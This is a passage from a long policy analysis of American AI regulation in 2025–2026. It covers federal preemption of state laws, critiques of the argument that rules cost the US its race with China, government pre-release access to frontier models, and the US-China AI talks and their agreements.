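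David Sacks, who left his White House post in March 2026, was the Trump administration's best-known opponent of AI regulation. When DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in January 2025, he wrote that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI. He said Biden had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same."

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025 and failed. Trump then acted alone on December 11. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if they were to win. He did not name China. The order has four main parts:

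- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
- Two federal commissions look for ways to override state laws with rules of their own.
- White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress, which must leave alone state laws on child safety, most rules for data centers, and states' own use of AI.

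Trump made three complaints about state AI laws: that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, that some laws make models give ideologically biased answers, and that some regulate business in other states. The first could affect how fast companies work, but the merits of the other two don't depend on competition with China. His main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Such a law could be badly written, but it has little to do with who builds the best frontier model.

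### Preemption at the end of 2026

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration has mostly had to rely on threats and proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state laws.

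Federal pressure may have had the most effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the state's AI law in court. Before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." But Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already delayed it once, so they might have weakened it anyway.

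Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June. It would have blocked state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

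They followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with stricter duties for larger developers. Obernolte, a supporter of the race, used it to argue for these safeguards. He said the bill would protect Americans and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

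The bill would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let stricter state laws stand. If federal law gave a company 15 days to report an accident, a state could still demand a report within three. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of her version. It would protect the public better, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which was the original complaint.

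### The case for a single standard

Supporters of preemption have a good argument that does not depend on China. A company usually offers the same AI model across the country and cannot easily build a separate one for each state. If every state defines "high-risk" AI differently and sets its own deadlines and audits, the company must either track every state's rules or follow the strictest ones everywhere. If it follows the strictest, legislators in one large state decide what customers across the country can use. Google can hire lawyers to handle this, but a company with ten employees may not be able to.

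The number of proposals makes the concern reasonable. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, although only about a tenth became law. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of what the differences between those laws cost, and the nearest figure is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated that if every state passed its own privacy law, businesses could face more than $1 trillion in costs over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small firms. AI laws may cost much more or much less.

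Abiri opposes deregulation but supplies another figure that helps its supporters. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. This is evidence that rules can be expensive, but Dodd-Frank is a single federal law, so a national AI standard could be expensive too.

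The argument is weaker when supporters apply it to the race with China. Private investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into American AI in 2025 while states were passing these laws, and Trump boasted of "trillions of dollars of investments" in the same order in which he called the laws a threat. Small firms and businesses that use AI probably bear most of the burden, while a few very large companies build the models that keep America ahead. The state laws that affect those companies, such as California's 2025 law on frontier models, mostly require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

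A patchwork of state AI laws is a reason to replace them with a federal law, but not a good reason to block them for ten years without a replacement, as the House bill would have done.

### Abiri's test of the race argument

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first. He then asks whether removing rules would improve it. His name for the policy is the "Regulation Sacrifice," and he thinks it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

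1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead improves security by more than weak rules damage it.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. But Abiri tests an extreme version, in which every month gained is worth more than any reduction in risk. A more moderate supporter would say only that some rules cause more delay than their benefits justify. To answer that claim, Abiri would have to compare the benefits and delays of particular rules, which he rarely does.

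### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri's best evidence for the first point is that the American lead on the Arena website shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He argues that know-how spreads because companies publish models that anyone can copy, researchers change jobs, and the price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in about two years.

Newer figures partly contradict him. The lead on Arena was slightly larger in March 2026 than when he measured it, and American models have stayed about seven months ahead on average since 2023. China usually matches an American model quickly, but by then American companies have released a better one. A short lead is valuable if a country can renew it every few months, especially if its military and cyber defenders use the newest models.

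Yet this kind of lead also undermines the plan Abiri describes as "win first, tidy up later." If the country must keep racing to stay seven months ahead, it never reaches a point where it can safely add the missing rules.

### Whether rules slow development

Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation by making clear what a company has to do. He has little direct evidence from AI, and relies mostly on other industries:

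| Evidence | Result | Why it may not apply to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's "sandbox," in which financial firms test products under supervision | Approval took 40 percent less time | The comparison is with the regulator's normal process, not with having no rules |
| American drug reviews after reforms that began in 1992 | The median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 | Ten months is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI |
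| California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles | It helped create a market for Tesla | The rule required customers' money to go to the new technology |
| IBM's standards for tracking where data comes from | Clearing outside data took 58 percent less time | IBM reported on its own program, which no law required |
| A survey of institutional investors | 57 percent said clear rules were the main driver of growth | The survey was about digital assets, not AI |

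Abiri bases his claim that rules encourage innovation mainly on environmental regulation. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. A limit on pollution can push a company to redesign its factory, and the savings sometimes cover the cost of the rule. But even for environmental rules, one review that Abiri cites found mainly that the effects on competitiveness were small and that rules encouraged cleaner technology. By analogy, a rule on AI testing should produce better tests. It might not produce a more capable model any sooner, and a benefit that takes ten years to appear wouldn't help much in a contest measured in months.

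He is more convincing about Europe, which supporters of deregulation often use as a warning. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy. If Bradford is right, the United States could adopt some European-style rules without falling as far behind as Europe has.

Safeguards may still slow companies, but this evidence shows that the length of the delay depends on how officials design the rule and whether they have the staff to apply it. American drug reviews became faster after companies began paying fees that let the government hire more reviewers. An AI law with fixed deadlines and a well-staffed testing office would slow companies much less than the same law without them.

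### What follows from China's own rules

China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, although Sacks said it would "obviously not" restrain its own companies as Biden had restrained American ones. Companies must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values." Baidu waited roughly six months to release its ERNIE chatbot while officials assessed it, according to a study that Abiri cites. Later approvals were faster, and 346 services had completed registration by March 2025.

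China also softened the rules before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and a demand for truthfulness that no chatbot could have met. Abiri therefore describes China as stricter than Americans think but also willing to cut rules for speed. Both descriptions can be right, because the government relaxed procedures that slowed companies but kept its control over political speech.

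Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules and with far fewer advanced chips, which makes it hard to believe that any mandatory check would make America lose its lead. But China is still behind, and its rules may be one reason, although the chip shortage is probably a much bigger one. China's example also doesn't show which safeguards America should adopt, since testing whether a chatbot avoids discussing Tiananmen Square does nothing to prevent a cyberattack.

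Supporters of preemption have one useful point about China, which is that its companies answer to one national set of rules rather than 50. But that is an argument for a federal law with real requirements, like the one Obernolte and Trahan have proposed.

### Whether speed brings security

To test the third assumption, Abiri looks at three periods. In the near term, he expects AI to spread false information and help hackers. In May 2023, for instance, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down stock prices. Within one to three years, he thinks, AI could help many more people make biological weapons. Later, a government or company might lose control of AGI. In each period, deregulation would remove tools for reducing the danger, such as labels on synthetic images and tests before release.

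Abiri shows that rules could reduce these risks, but he doesn't show that the United States would be safer if it moved more slowly than China. An American labeling law would not bind a Russian propagandist using a Chinese model. Some of his details are also unreliable. He says the weights of Meta's Llama 3 "leaked within days," but Meta published them deliberately, and the leak he has in mind involved the first Llama, in 2023. The mistake doesn't undermine his broader point, because published weights spread even more easily than leaked ones.

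Events since his article support both sides. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) includes recent headlines that the moderator read out at a panel in Washington in September 2026. They reported that Iran had used an Anthropic model to target American warships and that Yemen's Houthi forces had tried to use one to build ballistic missiles. If the headlines are accurate, America's enemies did not need to win the race to benefit from it. Checks on customers and monitoring for misuse might have stopped them, at least until they found a model without such checks.

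Cybersecurity provides the best evidence for the other side. A lead of a few months can improve security, because defenders can use a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws to fix them before attackers have anything comparable. But defenders get this benefit only if they receive the model first, which requires someone to delay its general release as a safeguard.

### Government access before release

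In May 2026 the White House prepared an order based on this reasoning. Under it, AI companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor. On May 21, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump called it off. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to interfere with that lead.

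Trump's decision to delay the AI executive order is unusually direct evidence that race framing can weaken a safeguard, because he gave the lead over China as his reason. But he may have had other reasons. Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, all spoke to him shortly beforehand, though PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied having pressed for the delay. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation." Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

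Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The main change was to give the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14. If the American lead is about seven months, 90 days is more than two-fifths of it and 30 days is about a seventh. The review would shorten the lead by less than that, though, because a company can keep developing its next model while the government examines the last one. Chinese companies also can't use distillation to copy a model before outsiders have access to it.

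*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the new order in the Federal Register, explains how the access works. The National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered." Developers can then share a covered model with the government and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defending their networks.

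These measures protect both the public and the U.S. lead, but only against the danger of hacking. They would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The order also specifies no response if officials find a serious problem. It rules out any mandatory license, so a company could release the model against the government's advice.

Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought that taking part could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declined would risk scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation," as King & Spalding reported.

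### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration had in practice created a licensing system.

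That description seems fair. If officials can make a company withdraw a product until they are satisfied, the company needs their permission to sell it, regardless of the order's wording. The administration had used a tool from the race with China to do something that most opponents of AI regulation would have rejected if it had been proposed as a law.

The withdrawal could have protected the public if the models were dangerous in the wrong hands. It's harder to see how it protected America's lead, since it kept the country's most advanced models from customers for 19 days, though it might have done so by keeping foreign rivals from studying or copying them. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor way to deal with a model that might harm Americans through fraud or bad medical advice.

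The greatest weakness of this approach is secrecy. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. But without any public standard, companies cannot know what to fix, and voters cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. That question was especially awkward for Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. Under a state law that requires companies to publish their safety plans, outsiders can at least read the plans.

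### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force marked at least a change of tone from three weeks earlier, when Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax."

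The choice of leader suggests the task force's purpose. Intelligence agencies are good at monitoring foreign governments and protecting secrets, which should help the United States keep its lead. They have less experience protecting consumers or explaining their decisions in public. Clayton is a partial exception because he once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The task force could protect the public if it makes companies fix dangerous models, but two months after the announcement there is little evidence of whether it will.

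Trump's later remarks don't make clear how much AI regulation he wants. In early November he said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

### What Americans want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said so, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

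People answering these polls did not have to weigh their worries against competition. A 2025 survey by Gallup and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project came closer to measuring that tradeoff. In it, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

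Politicians who oppose AI rules in the name of the national interest are asking for a trade that most voters say they would refuse. Polls can't show how much a particular rule would slow American companies, though, and people might answer differently if they thought China was about to overtake the United States.

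## Whether China is running the same race, and the talks between the two governments

China is competing hard to spread AI through its economy and armed forces and to end its dependence on American chips, but there is little public sign that its government is rushing to build superintelligence. People who oppose AI rules because of China usually assume that it is racing toward the same goal as the United States, which the evidence only partly supports. In 2026 the two governments began official talks on AI.

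### The argument that the race began as fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge University researcher who studies AI risks, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a U.S.-China race for dominance began largely as a fiction promoted in the West. He accepts that the two countries compete, but disputes the stronger claim that China is rushing to build AGI or superintelligence first and would use it to dominate everyone else.

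Much of his case rests on the fact that no Chinese state project to concentrate chips and researchers on AGI had come to light. China's official plans, including the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, treated the technology mainly as a way to improve industry and public services. China had also regulated AI early and joined international discussions of its dangers, signing a declaration on frontier AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023.

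Private investment figures fit this account. In 2024 American private investors put about $109 billion into AI, nearly twelve times the Chinese total, according to Stanford HAI, though that comparison leaves out much of China's state funding. The most prominent calls to race also came from Americans. In a widely read essay in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in November 2024 gave almost no evidence of a Chinese one.

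Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the race, which he considers a fiction, could become real. If Chinese leaders hear that Washington wants to dominate the world with AI, and then lose access to chips for that reason, they have grounds to start racing. This security dilemma makes his argument harder to test, because signs of a Chinese sprint after 2025 could mean either that he misjudged China or that his warning was right.

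### What Chinese leaders and plans say

Xi Jinping's statements support both sides. In 2021 he called technology the main battlefield of competition between states. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for a "whole-nation" effort and self-reliance, which sounds like mobilization, but he also called for a focus on applications. Three months later he asked whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. If he expected AGI to determine within a few years which country would lead this century, he probably wouldn't have worried about building too many data centers.

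The government's main AI program since then has been the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets with models a year behind the best American ones.

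The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues AI Plus. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, also called for "extraordinary measures" to make decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Their aim is to make China independent of foreign suppliers, though the language is that of a race. China's approach to buying American chips suggests the same priority. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government in a short sprint would want every good chip it could buy. But Chinese companies also had access to smuggled chips and to computing power rented abroad, so the low orders are only moderate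 evidence of patience.

### Military buyers and the laboratories' ambitions

The strongest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from the Chinese military and the country's AI companies. China's 2019 defense white paper described warfare as moving toward "intelligentized" forms, which depend on AI. Georgetown University researchers later found that the Chinese military had awarded more than 2,800 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Reuters found a dozen military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and the state arms maker Norinco showed a combat support vehicle that used them. China is clearly in the race if the goal is to put AI to military use. But contracts for drones and planning software are not evidence of a project to build superintelligence, and the Pentagon buys the same kinds of tools.

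Chinese laboratories openly say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the company's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only the first step toward artificial superintelligence. Wu was also selling cloud services to his audience, but his ambition is hard to dismiss because Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure.

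Few of these companies expect to win soon. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He blamed a shortage of compute. His team used most of its chips to serve customers and had few left for research.

Private ambition alone doesn't prove that Beijing is racing to AGI. But private companies also do most of the racing in the United States, so it would be unfair to count OpenAI's goals as part of an American race and ignore Alibaba's. How closely the Chinese state has begun to direct its laboratories matters more. By July 2026 Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to their country's most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Li (2026), in *US-China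 AI rivalry, part 1*, described both governments as treating AI more as strategic infrastructure under national control than as a growing industry.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore strongest for the years before 2025 and for the race to superintelligence. It is much weaker for military AI and has probably become less accurate since he made it.

### Kyle Chan's several races

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks China is running several races at once. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limits on the industry and Beijing's policy lead Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress."

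One is efficiency, because a company with few chips has to get more out of each one. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. It sends the text to a few specialized parts and leaves the rest idle, so each answer takes much less computing power.

China is also competing on adoption, mainly through its AI Plus program. Lower running costs encourage adoption by making a factory owner, for example, more likely to install an AI inspector. Chinese companies release many strong open-weight models, which developers abroad can build on without paying for each answer. A country could win these competitions while its best model remained seven months behind.

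Chan's account explains Chinese behavior better than the idea of a single race to AGI, but it doesn't settle what China would do with more compute. If Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency mainly because they lack chips, then a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking or freer American chip sales might lead them to join the frontier race at full speed. If Beijing would prefer adoption even with enough chips, more chips would mostly mean more AI in factories and offices. Supporters of export controls tend to expect the first outcome.

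### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's program before. After the Sputnik launch in October 1957, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, than the United States. These forecasts came from the government's national intelligence estimates and from journalists, and the columnist Joseph Alsop's were among the most alarming in the press.

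| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National intelligence estimate | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest |
| August 1958 | National intelligence estimate | 100 possible in 1960, 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| Summer 1958 | Alsop | 1,000 by 1961, 2,000 by 1963 |
| September 1961 | National intelligence estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later evidence | Historians | About 4 ready for use in 1961 |

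By the fall of 1961 the United States had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missiles aboard submarines, and the missile gap was in its favor.

Analysts made this mistake partly because they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would want that many. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare, and the Soviets deployed only a handful while they worked on better ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the high estimates, but he couldn't explain why without revealing secret spy flights. Satellite photographs from late 1960 onward showed that the estimates were too high.

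Several people and organizations gained from the false estimates. The Air Force used them to ask for more missiles and bombers. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got some of his alarming figures from an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and in February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters it didn't exist. Khrushchev gained too, because the bluff made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was.

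Kennedy still expanded the missile force, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. McNamara said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have let the country build a smaller arsenal. Moscow put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Belief in a gap that did not exist had helped bring about a Soviet buildup, and Ó hÉigeartaigh fears the same could happen with AI.

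The comparison has limits. Nobody outside the Soviet government could count its missiles in 1958, but anyone can test a Chinese model today, and tests show China only months behind. American officials also say the United States is ahead, so they are not inventing a Chinese lead. The comparison fits best where the evidence is secret, as it is for any Chinese state program to build AGI.

American intelligence has also underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. So the missile gap justifies asking for evidence about China's intentions, but not assuming they are harmless.

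### From unofficial meetings to the talks of July 2026

Before 2026, most serious discussion of AI between the two countries took place outside government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing had held expert meetings on AI and national security since 2019. They wrote a joint glossary because American and Chinese specialists often meant different things by the same word. In July 2025, leading scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and called for red lines on AI behavior that countries could verify. Experts in such meetings can explore ideas that officials cannot yet propose, but cannot commit their governments to anything.

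The two governments have held few official talks on AI. The Biden administration held one round with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue. By then both governments were worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had been released to a limited group in April. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

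The two sides wanted different things from the talks. In May Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. AsiaOne reported that analysts expected China to ask about Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. One person familiar with the preparations said China wanted technical discussions, not political ones.

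American and Chinese officials met in Chengdu in July 2026, though this was not the promised dialogue. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. That same month, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the U.S. Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026).

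Observers in each country thought the other government had tactical reasons to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. In CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), American analysts thought Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Both may be right, and the talks can still be useful even if each side has selfish reasons for joining them.

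### What Trump and Xi agreed

The first formal AI dialogue under Trump took place in Manhattan on September 20, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent met Chinese officials and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not up for negotiation. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the session as part of the regular trade consultations. Trade officials have the advantage of meeting often, but they don't test frontier models or command armed forces.

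Trump and Xi then approved the idea at their summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists the results that the White House announced:

- a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November
- a channel for communicating about AI incidents
- a shared name for the technology, "super intelligence," which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence"

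The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government explained what would count as an AI incident or what it would have to tell the other. This matters because the most dangerous cases may not look like AI incidents at first. When an American analyst's chatbot wrongly linked a Chinese ship to nuclear smuggling, the officers planning to board the ship thought they were dealing with a weapons shipment, so they would have had no reason to use the new channel.

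A channel between the two governments is also useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treating AI as a race thus limited what the talks could achieve, at least on the American side, but it didn't prevent them. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

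The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes." He also described the agreement more narrowly: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version might forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would let a commander order an attack and leave every later choice to software, so neither country would have to change its weapons.

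China's public account is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Bessent was on the trip and had no obvious reason to invent one. But until Beijing confirms the agreement or the two governments publish a text, it is best to treat it as an oral understanding that the American side has described.

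Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its new limits on China's remote access to American chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The leaders were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Dominance first

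People who put dominance first want the United States to secure its lead before it accepts any limits. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At a congressional hearing that month, members of both parties supported keeping the lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). After Shenzhen, Bessent said a technological lead was also the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using.

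This position assumes that China would use a lead against the United States and would break any agreement it could break secretly. Verification therefore matters little to the position's supporters, who don't expect to rely on Chinese promises. The assumption is cautious, and it protects the United States from relying on a promise that China would break. But it doesn't account for accidents, which can harm the United States even if China keeps every promise. It also gives Chinese leaders no reason to believe that the United States would show restraint if it won the race.

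Bessent himself led the talks, so wanting dominance doesn't rule out diplomacy. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said that talking lets Americans see where China is going and understand its vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States.

### Compete and cooperate

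Gina Raimondo, who oversaw the chip controls as President Biden's commerce secretary, wrote in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that the United States should "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with it on the risks. Later that October she told a forum in New Delhi that no country, company or industry could manage AI alone and that countries needed common standards, according to *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. She said she was not asking anyone to slow down.

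Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called for "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). He argued that the Chinese Communist Party has as much reason as Americans do to fear "rogue AI agents" breaking into its computer systems and water utilities.

Raimondo and Walkinshaw assume only that China's leaders, friendly or not, want to avoid certain disasters out of self-interest, which is a modest and believable claim. Xi's repeated statements about human control are consistent with it, though such statements are easy for him to make. Some forms of cooperation also need very little verification. If Beijing warns Washington that a stolen model is attacking power companies, for example, American engineers can look for the attack themselves.

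Other forms of cooperation are harder. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is almost impossible to check from outside, because a drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and a software update could switch it from one to the other overnight. Exchanging test methods could also help a rival improve its models, especially if the tests measure hacking ability. The position is strongest on warnings and accidents, and it weakens as promises begin to restrict what each military can do.

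Raimondo also assumes that cooperation can survive competition. The 2026 talks support this so far, since Xi met Trump days after Washington tightened the chip rules. But the two governments have agreed on little that required either to make a sacrifice, so the relationship hasn't yet been seriously tested.

### Slow down

A third group wants both countries to stop or delay the most dangerous work. In October 2025 thousands of people, including Hinton and Yao, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The next month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computing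 and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities.

This position depends on verification more than the other two do. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay critical of the popular scenario *AI 2027*, quotes the scenario's question about a halt in research: "How could such an agreement be monitored and enforced?" The institute proposes counting chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, large data centers are hard to hide, and inspectors could examine what the machines were running.

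That plan is more practical than inspecting ideas or computer code. But if around a million restricted chips have already been smuggled into China, as SemiAnalysis's estimate implies, nobody outside China has a reliable list of where they are, which would be a serious problem from the start. Beijing has no reason to help find them under export controls. It could help under a treaty, but inspectors would have to judge whether its list was complete. Researchers may also learn to train dangerous models with less compute, so the limit would have to fall over time.

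Supporters of a slowdown have to assume that leaders in both countries could come to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, but they don't have to assume that Chinese leaders are trustworthy. Xi's remarks leave that possibility open, but China's spending on chips and its laboratories' ambitions give little reason to expect that shift soon. The U.S. government hasn't made that shift either, since Trump rejected robust regulation of AI on the same day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

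## Whether racing makes AI less safe

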